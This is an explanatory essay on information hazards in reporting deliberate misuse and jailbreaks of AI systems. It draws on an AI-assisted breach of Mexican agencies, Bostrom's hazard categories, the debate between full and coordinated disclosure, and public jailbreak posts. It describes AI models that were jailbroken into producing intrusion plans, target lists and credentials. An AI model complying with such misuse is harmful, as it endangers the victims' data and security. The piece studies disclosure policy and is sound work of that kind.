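# Information hazards in reporting deliberate misuse and jailbreaks of AI systems

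## What a misuse report contains and which parts can do harm

In a misuse incident, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, or tries to. AI companies, security firms, journalists and public databases publish accounts of these incidents, partly to warn possible victims and partly to help other companies spot the same misuse on their own systems. But an account detailed enough to help a defender may also help the next attacker. A risk that comes from spreading true information is called an information hazard. People who have considered this risk in AI tend to take one of three positions: publish the details, publish them once the weakness is fixed, or share them only with a restricted group of readers.

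According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026), a small group of people broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. They took 195 million identities and detailed tax records, and 15.5 million vehicle registry records. They used two AI products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, described the attack in a blog post on February 24 and published a technical report on April 10.

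Public accounts differ in how much of this they include. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) gives few details. It is an entry in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its machine-written summary names the AI products and covers the attackers' success in getting round the safeguards, the sort of help they obtained and the amount of data they stole (150 gigabytes). A would-be imitator would learn almost nothing from it, and neither would an engineer at another ministry who wants to know whether the same thing could happen there. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) gives slightly more detail. It quotes Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, as saying that the AI produced thousands of detailed reports, with plans ready for a human to carry out.

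The accounts also conflict. The Star described one hacker, while Live Science described a small group. Live Science listed GPT-4.1 among the tools used in the breach, but OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the hacker's requests and that it had banned the accounts. To settle the disagreement about OpenAI's tools, an outsider would need to see the attackers' prompts and the models' responses, which are also what would most help someone repeat the attack.

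### Incidents, jailbreaks and flaws

Many misuse incidents involve a jailbreak, or safeguard bypass, which is a way of prompting an AI system that gets it past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Jailbreaks and misuse incidents overlap, but either can occur alone. A tester can find a jailbreak and report it to the company when there is no attacker or victim. A swindler who asks a chatbot for a courteous business letter needs no jailbreak, because the request looks harmless and the harm comes from how the swindler uses the letter.

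"Flaw" is a wider term, meaning any condition in an AI system that allows unsafe or unwanted behaviour, whether or not harm has occurred. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) treat a flaw as a hazard inside the system that can lead to an event once the system is out in the world and somebody could encounter the hazard. They call the event a near miss if it could have done harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. They count only near misses and harm events as incidents. So a jailbreak that nobody has used against anyone is a flaw, and a failed attempt to do damage with it is arguably a near miss.

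In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A model that gives an honest user the wrong dose of a medicine has a flaw, but no attacker is involved. Every jailbreak exploits a vulnerability in the safeguards, yet misuse still fits awkwardly into conventional security reporting. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that conventional security reports assume a malicious actor exploits a weakness in a system and harms its operator. Safety work, by contrast, protects outsiders from the AI system.

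The Mexican case has elements of both. The attackers got past an AI company's safeguards, but those who lost data were Mexican citizens and agencies. There were at least two sets of weaknesses with different owners, one in the AI safeguards and one in the agencies' networks, and fixing one does not fix the other. This makes a rule like "publish after the fix" harder to apply, because it has to specify whose fix counts.

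Legal definitions of an AI incident cover only some cases of misuse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The OECD's covers harm from the "use" of an AI system, which is broad enough to include deliberate misuse, but the harm must have happened. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" also requires that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts near harm as well. California's law on frontier models covers four kinds of critical incident, and a customer's misuse of a working model would seem to qualify only where a catastrophic risk has materialised. A blocked attempt at misuse can therefore count as an incident for the database but not for a regulator. Even where the law requires a report, the report goes to an authority, and whoever writes the public version generally decides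 what it contains.

Some entries in a threat report, which is a company's account of misuse it has detected and stopped, are only suspected of being deliberate misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case from the threat report Anthropic published in September 2026. The company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Legitimate biology and weapons work can look alike, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic could not determine which purpose the research served. The company chose to err on the side of caution. An author who treats such a case as confirmed misuse may accuse an honest scientist.

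### Four kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" and, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined it as a risk that "arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" and that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do harm, but he set it aside. He also declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. So calling a passage of a misuse report an information hazard is not a sufficient reason to cut it.

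Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Four of his forms matter most here.

A data hazard is a risk created by spreading specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In a misuse report, the equivalent is the exact wording of a working jailbreak or attack code that a model wrote, because a reader can copy either one without understanding it.

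An idea hazard is a general idea that can lead to harm even without specifics. Bostrom observed that the general idea of a fission bomb may be enough guidance for a suitably prepared developer, and that sometimes just showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will do it. The news that a few people with two commercial AI products broke into nine government agencies is an idea hazard in this sense, though it contains no method.

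Attention hazards are easier to miss, because the information may already be public. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm and has to search for a good one, so anyone who points to an especially promising one shortens the search. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described its cases as "examples of the most notable and novel threat activity we've identified to date". That selection makes the report useful to defenders, but on Bostrom's argument it also does some of the attacker's searching. The account of the grant application gave the name of the virus and the properties that the researchers hoped to change. A specialist would probably find nothing new there, but someone who had never thought of that virus might. So the common defence that a fact is "already out there" is weaker than it sounds, although it does count against the data hazard.

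The fourth form is the template hazard. People model themselves on others, often without noticing, and a bad role model can do harm by example. A magazine profile of a lone fraudster who made a fortune with a chatbot could still provide such a model after an editor deleted every technical sentence. A reader who acted on it would be a copycat, meaning a person who commits an act after learning of it, or of its method, from an account of an earlier one. Whether real readers behave this way is an empirical question. Bostrom added a related category, the evocation hazard, for vivid descriptions that stir up reactions dry prose would not, so tone matters as well as content.

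Leaving things out also carries a risk. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he called rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A report that draws attention to its omissions might similarly interest people who collect jailbreaks in what it left out.

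### Deliberate acts in aviation and medicine

Proposals for reporting AI incidents often borrow from other industries, which have reported dangerous events for decades. Wei and Heim drew lessons from nine, including aviation and healthcare. These industries offer few rules for writing up a deliberate act, because the best-known reporting systems mostly pass such cases to someone else.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the US, began the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. It soon arranged for NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports, so that pilots and controllers would not have to confess directly to their own regulator. NASA removes the names and publishes findings. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for people who report. The FAA will not use a report in any enforcement action unless it concerns a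 crime or an accident. If the FAA finds out about the violation in some other way, it will waive the fine or suspension, provided that the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate" and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had a clean record for five years and have filed the report within ten days.

A pilot who broke a rule on purpose, without committing a crime, gets the protection against use of the report but not the waiver, while a criminal gets neither. NASA staff screen incoming reports and send those of criminal offences to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the names still attached. NASA asks people not to submit reports of crimes such as hijacking, bomb threats and drug running. NASA (2021) quotes the rule, under which accidents and criminal offences are "wholly excluded from the Program".

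The hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) drew a similar line. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms*, as it stood online in 2020, lists four kinds of intentional unsafe act: crimes, acts that someone knew were unsafe and meant to commit, acts connected with a provider's drinking or drug use, and abuse of a patient. These cases go to an administrative investigation or a similar channel rather than to root cause analysis, in which a team keeps asking why an event happened until it finds something in the system that the hospital can redesign. The center's *VA's Approach to Patient Safety*, also from 2020, explains that the programme's goal is to prevent inadvertent harm and that only an intentionally unsafe act can bring blame and punishment.

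Vermont is a partial exception. The Vermont Department of Health (2024) has a form for these acts in its patient-safety system, with boxes for an alleged crime, a purposefully unsafe act and so on. But the form collects facts for the state and is not a model for telling the public about them.

Aviation has a legal category that covers knowledge about deliberate attack. National Archives' *CUI Category* describes Sensitive Security Information as information from security activities, including research, whose release the responsible department has judged detrimental to transport security. *What is SSI?*, from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency in charge of airport screening, explains that people who receive such information for their work become "covered persons" with a special duty to protect it. The regulation carries penalties. These rules determine who may read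 what, but they don't help with the public version, and an AI company that sends a jailbreak to a competitor cannot make the recipient a covered person.

These systems can separate honest mistakes from attacks because the readers differ. Reports of honest mistakes, such as a botched landing, can be detailed because almost every reader wants to prevent a repeat, and the sensitive part is the reporter's name. In a misuse report the sensitive part is how the misuse worked, and removing names doesn't hide that. Cybersecurity, another of the nine industries, is closer to misuse reporting. Security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a weakness privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes.

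### The layers of a report

AI incident reporting templates do not yet separate risky details from harmless ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase with five standard components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. In a misuse report, nearly everything an imitator wants would fall under "technical data", along with much that is safe to publish. A finer division follows.

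| Layer | Main hazard | Who needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That it happened | Idea (it is possible), some attention | The public, legislators, people who count incidents |
| Who did it | Template | Police, other AI companies that may have the same customer |
| The harm | Template (the payoff), attention (the promising target) | Victims, regulators |
| The general class of method | Idea | Developers of other AI systems, safety researchers |
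| The exact inputs | Data | The model's developer, developers of similar models, testers who check a fix |
| The model's outputs | Data | Defenders of the target, anyone judging what the AI contributed |
| The defence | Data or idea, for people who want to evade it | Other developers, outsiders judging whether the company did enough |

Attack detail is the information in a report that would help a reader repeat the misuse. Most of it is in the inputs and outputs, and some is in the class of method.

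The outputs in a misuse report may deserve at least as much care as the inputs, though discussion tends to centre on the inputs, perhaps because a jailbreak is so compact to print or withhold. A jailbreak is useful only while it still works on some AI system, whereas working attack code or a plan with a list of targets can be used without one, and remains just as dangerous after the model's safeguards change. According to Simpson, the plans in the Mexican case included which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. Publishing those details would have endangered the agencies first of all.

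Investigating an incident that involves an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision, takes more than the exact inputs. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, argue that investigators need the whole course of events, including message histories, connected systems, execution logs and the agent's memory. They also note that the purpose of incident reports is unsettled, and that one candidate is to let others reproduce the incident. For misuse this goal is risky, because a record that lets an investigator reproduce an attack would let anyone else who had it do the same. Keeping the record private reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, and the experts raised the risk of leaks and of attacks on the reporting infrastructure. A report can instead publish short excerpts. Ortutay mentions that Anthropic printed snippets of malicious code and prompts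 in its September report, and how much a snippet gives away depends on what the reader already has.

The class of method is the layer where a sensible compromise is hardest to find. It is about the least detail another developer can use, since "someone misused a chatbot" gives a safety team nothing to test. But if Bostrom was right about prepared readers, it is also all a skilled attacker needs. The same sentence can therefore be harmless to share with most readers and quite useful to a few. Anthropic puts this layer at the centre of its reporting. Its *Threat Intelligence* page describes the purpose of its regular reports as detailing the methods that malicious actors use. The company also passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so at least two versions of some cases presumably exist. This is a simple form of tiered access, which means giving different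 readers different amounts of the same report.

Identity is easier to handle. Police need a name, and another AI company may need account information, but the general reader seldom needs either. Anthropic gives its threat actors code designations, which let readers follow a group from one report to the next without personal details that they might admire. When intent is in doubt, as with the grant application, naming a scientist as a bioweapons suspect would do harm even if the suspicion were false. Bostrom's definition leaves out harm from false suspicions because it covers only true information.

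A report has to state the size of the harm so that victims know what the thieves took and regulators can apply a definition based on harm. But a figure like 195 million identities also shows potential attackers how much a small group can achieve.

The defence layer of a misuse report gets less thought than it should. Anthropic wrote that it "used what we learned to strengthen our safeguards", which is too vague to help either an attacker or another company's safety team. If the company described the signals that led it to an account, other developers could look for them, but attackers could also use the description to avoid them. Bostrom calls the second effect an enemy hazard, meaning that an opponent who obtains the information becomes stronger.

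These hazards can change over time. *Incident reporting for AI safety*, by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, favours wide reporting of incidents but identifies active, unfixed misuse threats as dangerous to share. An input may lose its value to attackers after a repair, if a repair is possible, but an output keeps its value until the target changes. Gambit's blog post and technical report came out 45 days apart. An AI company can ban an account or adjust a safeguard on its own, but nine public agencies must each repair their own network, and the plans for attacking them remain usable until they do.

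## The case for publishing attack details

The argument for publishing attack details comes mostly from computer security, where people debated it long before chatbots existed. Its supporters favour full disclosure, meaning that whoever finds a weakness publishes everything about it, including how to exploit it. They argue that attackers easily find methods without help from publications, and that too many defenders need the details for anyone to list them all. They also argue that companies neglect weaknesses until they become public, and that secrecy hides the scale of the problem from users and lawmakers.

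### The full-disclosure movement

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a weakness in a program usually told only the company that made it. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that checked reports, alerted the companies and published the details once a fix was ready. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2001) writes in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that companies felt no urgency because CERT published nothing until there was a fix. Many weaknesses stayed open for years, and some companies threatened the people who reported them.

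Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list, in November 1993 so that anyone interested in security could share weaknesses and discuss remedies. Goerzen and Coleman write in *From subversives to CEOs* that much of its appeal was that nobody screened the posts before they reached readers. CERT's advisories tended to be vague. The first post in Bugtraq's archive discussed a recent one, and the first reply thanked the poster for leaving out the "legal noise". Chasin introduced moderation in 1995, at first to reduce chatter. Later, moderation also kept out credit card numbers and exploit code with hidden malicious programs, so even a list devoted to full disclosure limited what it published.

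The movement's favourite target was Microsoft. In March 1997 the software developer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT protected passwords, and Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw. Hackers kept up the pressure for years with conference talks, insulting posts and more tools. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft hired some of its old critics. Goerzen and Coleman give the campaign much of the credit for this change. Their full report, *Wearing Many Hats*, draws on dozens of interviews, and people who took part in a campaign have some reason to remember it as decisive. A run of destructive computer worms in 2001 may have done as much to change minds at Microsoft.

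Schneier's essay also gives the clearest statement of what the two sides disagree about. He imagined a graph of the danger from a weakness over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the weakness, jumps when somebody writes a tool that exploits it automatically, and falls after a patch, though never quite to zero, because many people don't install it. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure, and both sides want to minimize it. Secrecy keeps the danger lower but may prolong it, while publication increases the danger but shortens it if the company responds.

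Suppose a secret weakness causes one unit of harm a day and the company takes 300 days to fix it, for a total of 300 units. If publication multiplies the daily harm by five but gets the weakness fixed in 30 days, the total falls to 150. If the company cannot fix it, publication does as much harm in 60 days as secrecy would in 300, and the harm continues. The argument that publication shortens the window of exposure therefore depends heavily on a fix being possible.

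### What attackers already know

Supporters of full disclosure point out that the person who publishes a weakness is often not the first to find it, and that attackers may have been sharing it for months or years. Recent evidence about jailbreaks seems to support this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. (Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.) In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave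 also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

A supporter of secrecy might answer that this evidence shouldn't be given too much weight, because the people at the institute do this for a living and their speed is weak evidence of what a fraudster working alone could do. The techniques were also easy to combine because somebody had published them. If earlier jailbreakers had kept quiet, finding a new jailbreak might have been harder. So if one more publication adds little, that is partly because of all the previous ones. The amount a published jailbreak helps someone who could not have found it themselves is called uplift, and the argument that publishing is acceptable because jailbreaks are easy to find works only if uplift is small.

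### Who counts as a defender

Limiting a report to the people who need it requires someone to know who they are. Schneier was wary of giving paying subscribers early news of weaknesses, and he praised full disclosure for telling everyone at the same time. *anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, a column by the team behind the security book *Hacking Exposed*, gave a more practical reason for full disclosure. It said published details were sometimes a system administrator's last hope of getting senior managers to take security seriously. Those managers would probably not have been on a restricted list of recipients.

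*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, from Schneier on Security, describes a current example. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. That is a reasonable list of the firms that make widely used software, but far more organisations run that software, such as the Mexican agencies that lost their citizens' records.

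Defenders also have less time than attackers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that defenders already spend their days sorting through alerts and responding to incidents, while criminals have a strong incentive to work out how to exploit a new weakness. Publishing findings, and code where appropriate, lets defenders share the work. But Lent and colleagues do not advocate publishing everything at once. They surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and were alarmed by how seldom researchers had adopted norms such as minimising harm and warning the vendor first.

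The best-known reply came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, argued that an administrator doesn't need to know how a weakness works to install a patch, any more than a person needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. All five worms he listed exploited weaknesses for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and file names. Companies had released patches, in some cases as much as a year earlier, but few people had installed them.

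Culp's reply works well where one company makes the fix for everyone. It works less well for a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards of several companies' models, because OpenAI cannot install a repair that Anthropic has made to Claude. Each developer has to make its own repair, which requires knowing at least the class of method and probably some examples. These developers are easier to list than the world's system administrators, though. The many firms that build products on somebody else's model and add their own safeguards are harder cases.

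### Whether publicity gets weaknesses fixed

Six years later, Schneier explained companies' behaviour in economic terms. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he wrote that a weakness in a program mostly hurts its users, so the company that sells the program treats the weakness as a public relations problem, and anyone who wants a fix has to make that problem worse. When researchers announced a weakness without details, he wrote, companies called it "theoretical" and went on ignoring it. He argued that companies started fixing weaknesses only when researchers published complete details.

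The main test of this claim is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT and the security firm SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched weaknesses that had become public and ones that had not. The study found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch arriving at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to more severe weaknesses, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

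The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data for 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The blogger suggested that this was because people tend to report the worst vulnerabilities privately and vendors fix the worst ones first. After allowing for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported vulnerabilities took about 35% longer to appear, or 63% longer in a revised model. Both models fitted poorly, explaining only 15% and 23% of the variation.

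The blogger may also have read the first model backwards. It is a Cox model, which estimates how likely an event, here a patch, is to happen at each moment, so a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner. The main coefficient for private reporting is positive. If the post describes the variable correctly, the 35% is therefore an advantage for private reports. At average severity, the published coefficients imply that a private report was about 2.8 times as likely as a public one to produce a patch at any moment in 2001 and 1.4 times as likely in 2002, but only 0.7 times as likely in 2003.

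The peer-reviewed estimate deserves more weight than a blog post's rough averages, but strong confidence in either direction would be misplaced, since the result seems to depend on how the analyst handles severity and time. The data are also more than 20 years old. In the study, "disclosure" means publishing information about a weakness, with or without a working attack. So even the favourable estimate does not show that companies act only once their customers have working attacks to use against them.

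Companies may act simply because they expect to be embarrassed. Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a reply to another of Schneier's posts, argued that companies respond to the threat of full disclosure and its effect on their customers. By 2007 Schneier mostly agreed. He thought giving the company a head start was a good idea, but only as long as the threat of publication remained. On this view, somebody has to publish occasionally to keep the threat believable.

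AI companies in 2026 resemble the software companies of the early 1990s. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that several leading developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting weaknesses, and that the programmes that accept them usually impose non-disclosure terms. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated response. Pressure seems to help. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, with no non-disclosure agreement, after the US government reportedly suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model because of what the model could do. But that pressure came from a government, and an alleged jailbreak was enough to prompt it, so the episode is better evidence for publicity than for publishing the method.

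### Jailbreakers who post openly

Many independent jailbreakers publish on the social network X, and one of the best known uses the name Pliny the Liberator. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's new GPT-OSS models there on August 6, 2025, and listed drugs, weapons and malware among the results. Pliny posted publicly even though OpenAI was offering $500,000 in a challenge that invited researchers to report new risks in the same models.

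GPT-OSS is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and OpenAI cannot recall or update every copy. This weakens the usual reason for reporting an attack privately, which is to give the developer time to fix the model before the details are public. It weakens the usual reason for publishing just as much, because embarrassing OpenAI could improve its next model but not the copies people have already downloaded.

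Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a frustrated researcher might go public to get attention, to retaliate, or to force a quick fix. They don't endorse the practice, and they consider a powerful jailbreak unsafe to post because others could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer acts. Schneier was tired of companies that published weaknesses to sell their own services, but he thought that a selfish motive did not make the information bad.

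In July 2026 the jailbreaker Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, despite doubting that publication would add danger. That doubt reflects the argument that jailbreaks are easy to discover. Withholding a jailbreak, even out of caution, prevents outsiders from checking whether it is as good as its finder says.

Publishing examples doesn't always settle the question either. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that in June, shortly after Fable 5 came out, Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted examples. Anthropic answered that they did not prove a real jailbreak, and readers had to trust one side or the other. Schneier described the same predicament in 2001, when Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but withheld the details for fear of prosecution. Intel called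 the flaw theoretical and said the system was secure, and customers could not check.

The strongest support for the claim that secrecy hides the scale of the problem is how developers handle jailbreak findings. If developers grade jailbreaks by their own unpublished rubrics, and the people who find them sign agreements not to talk, neither a hospital choosing a chatbot nor a legislator drafting a law can tell how often the safeguards fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly companies respond. Threat reports that leave out most of the detail don't provide this information.

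### Why AI may differ from software

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics answered with arguments borrowed from computer security. One of two students who rebuilt and published a version of the model compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is often the norm in software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined this borrowing in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argued that openness works in software because of particular facts about software that may not hold for AI.

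Shevlane and Dafoe first considered how much a publication helps attackers. It helps little if attackers would have found the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the related excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing, because researchers should ask which rule they would want their whole field to follow. Publication also does little for attackers who cannot understand it, or who would need much more skill and money to act on it. It most helps attackers in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Even knowledge meant for defence can help them.

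How much publishing an attack helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people would start working on it, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone at risk. Publication helps a lot in software, where programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the weakness completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. It helps much less with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a centrifuge design would help defenders even less, because it wouldn't help anyone build better protection against a nuclear weapon.

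Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits how people live rather than a flaw in code. They gave the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no company can patch. Software that detects fakes is only a partial defense, because attackers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

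Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research, and a supporter of openness can reply that jailbreaks are closer to software flaws. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot exploits a system that runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can change it for all customers at once. They counted this kind of central control in favour of disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google takes the opposite view, that such repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If Google is right, publishing a jailbreak is more like publishing the master-key trick.

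Schneier's own exceptions make the reply harder to sustain for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In 2001 he opposed publishing weaknesses in critical systems when they were hard to fix and exploiting them would do serious harm, and he called it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to distribute exploits that anyone could use. A universal jailbreak would seem to fall under both exceptions if anyone can copy and paste it, it elicits help with chemical weapons, and it is hard to fix. Full disclosure, at least as its best-known defender described it, does not support posting such a jailbreak.

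A better reply is that Shevlane and Dafoe weighed only the effect on security and said that openness has other benefits, such as letting outsiders hold laboratories to account. The claim about hidden scale is partly about those benefits, so it could hold even if publication helped attackers slightly more than defenders. It also requires publishing less detail than the other claims do. A legislator who wants to know how often and how badly a company's safeguards fail needs reliable counts and a severity grade from someone other than the company, not the text of the jailbreak. Schneier would answer that companies dismiss whatever outsiders cannot check. If so, someone independent has to see the details, even if the public does not.

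## The case for fixing first and publishing afterwards

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the compromise that settled most of the dispute over full disclosure in computer security. Whoever finds a weakness agrees with the company on an embargo, a period in which the company fixes the weakness and neither side tells the public. Both then publish. The embargo keeps the method from attackers while it still works, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry. Several groups now want to treat jailbreaks the same way.

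### From report to advisory

CERT, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), distinguishes five roles. The finder discovers the weakness. The reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. The deployer, such as a hospital's IT department, installs the repair. The coordinator is an outside body that helps the others deal with one another.

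CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how fixing first works when everyone cooperates. The reporter writes to the vendor, which checks the claim, acknowledges it quickly and says when it expects to release a patch. The reporter agrees to publish on the same day and may test the patch beforehand. As that day approaches, each side drafts an advisory, a public notice that explains the weakness and how to get the fix, and comments on the other's draft. Either may request a CVE number, which identifies the weakness in a public catalogue. The vendor may give the patch privately to companies that build on its product. The reporter gets credit on publication by signing one advisory, and the vendor often names the finder in the other, as Anthropic promises to do with the finder's permission.

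Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and stresses coordination when a weakness affects several vendors. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers the steps in between, when the vendor investigates and repairs the weakness. ISO/IEC marked 29147 for revision in September 2025.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* puts deployment last, after the public announcement. In ordinary software the announcement is part of the repair, because a hospital's IT department cannot install a patch it has not heard of. When the developer of a commercial chatbot fixes a jailbreak, the fix reaches every customer at once, so those customers don't need an advisory to be safe. That removes one of the best reasons for publishing full details, although publishing after the fix can still warn other developers and let outsiders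 judge the company.

When a vendor does not answer, the reporter can publish alone, though CERT/CC recommends sending the vendor a draft first. The reporter can also hand the case to CERT/CC, which may decline it if its staff are busy or the weakness is minor. If CERT/CC takes the case, it tries to reach the vendor and by default plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt. If the vendor still does not answer, CERT/CC tries to alert the companies that depend on the product, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway. CERT/CC decides what goes on its own website, but the reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

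A software vendor therefore gains little by ignoring a report, but an AI developer can gain more. When SpaceXAI answered a report of a universal jailbreak with only an automated message, it faced no disclosure deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest one motive for such silence, though they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular case. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help someone sue it for negligence, so the developer may prefer not to acknowledge the report at all.

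### Shorter deadlines

The most common deadline is 90 days. From 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown weaknesses in widely used software, followed a rule it called "90 + 30". A vendor had 90 days to fix a weakness. If it did so in time, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the end of this rule on November 13. Because AI models now find weaknesses so quickly, several people, some of them malicious, are more likely to find the same one, and a long embargo protects users less. Attackers can also use AI to work out a weakness from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days give users a false sense of security. Project Zero itself was finding several weaknesses a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Arghire (2026), in *Google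 Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the new window will be 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028.

Three days later Anthropic, the company behind Claude, followed with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cuts its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious weaknesses and 45 for the rest. The policy covers weaknesses that Anthropic finds in other people's software. The full text, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension if the vendor is making progress and sets a target of seven days if attackers are already exploiting the weakness. If the vendor does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish when the window closes. Anthropic still generally waits 30 days after a patch before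 giving full technical details, so it evidently thinks the delay protects people.

Silvanovich's first argument applies to jailbreaks too. Outside testers have found universal jailbreaks in leading models within hours, so whoever reports one should assume that others have found it or soon will. The argument about patches mostly does not apply, because an attacker can compare a software update with the old version, but a change to a chatbot's safeguards stays on the developer's computers. The attacker sees only that a jailbreak has stopped working. If anything, this makes a short embargo easier to defend for jailbreaks than for software, at least if developers can fix them before it ends.

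### No yes-or-no test and no version number

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the reporter and the vendor can agree on whether the weakness exists. With most software they can, because the attack either works or doesn't. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a machine-learning model has no clear line between an exploited state and a normal one. A model is expected to make some mistakes, so a single bad output is little proof of a weakness.

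Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 15% of attempts. The company announces a fix, and the reporter tries the jailbreak ten more times without success. Even if the company had changed nothing, ten failures in a row would happen about 20% of the time (0.85^10), and 20 in a row about 4% of the time. The reporter therefore needs a fair number of attempts to confirm a fix, and each attempt may break the company's usage rules.

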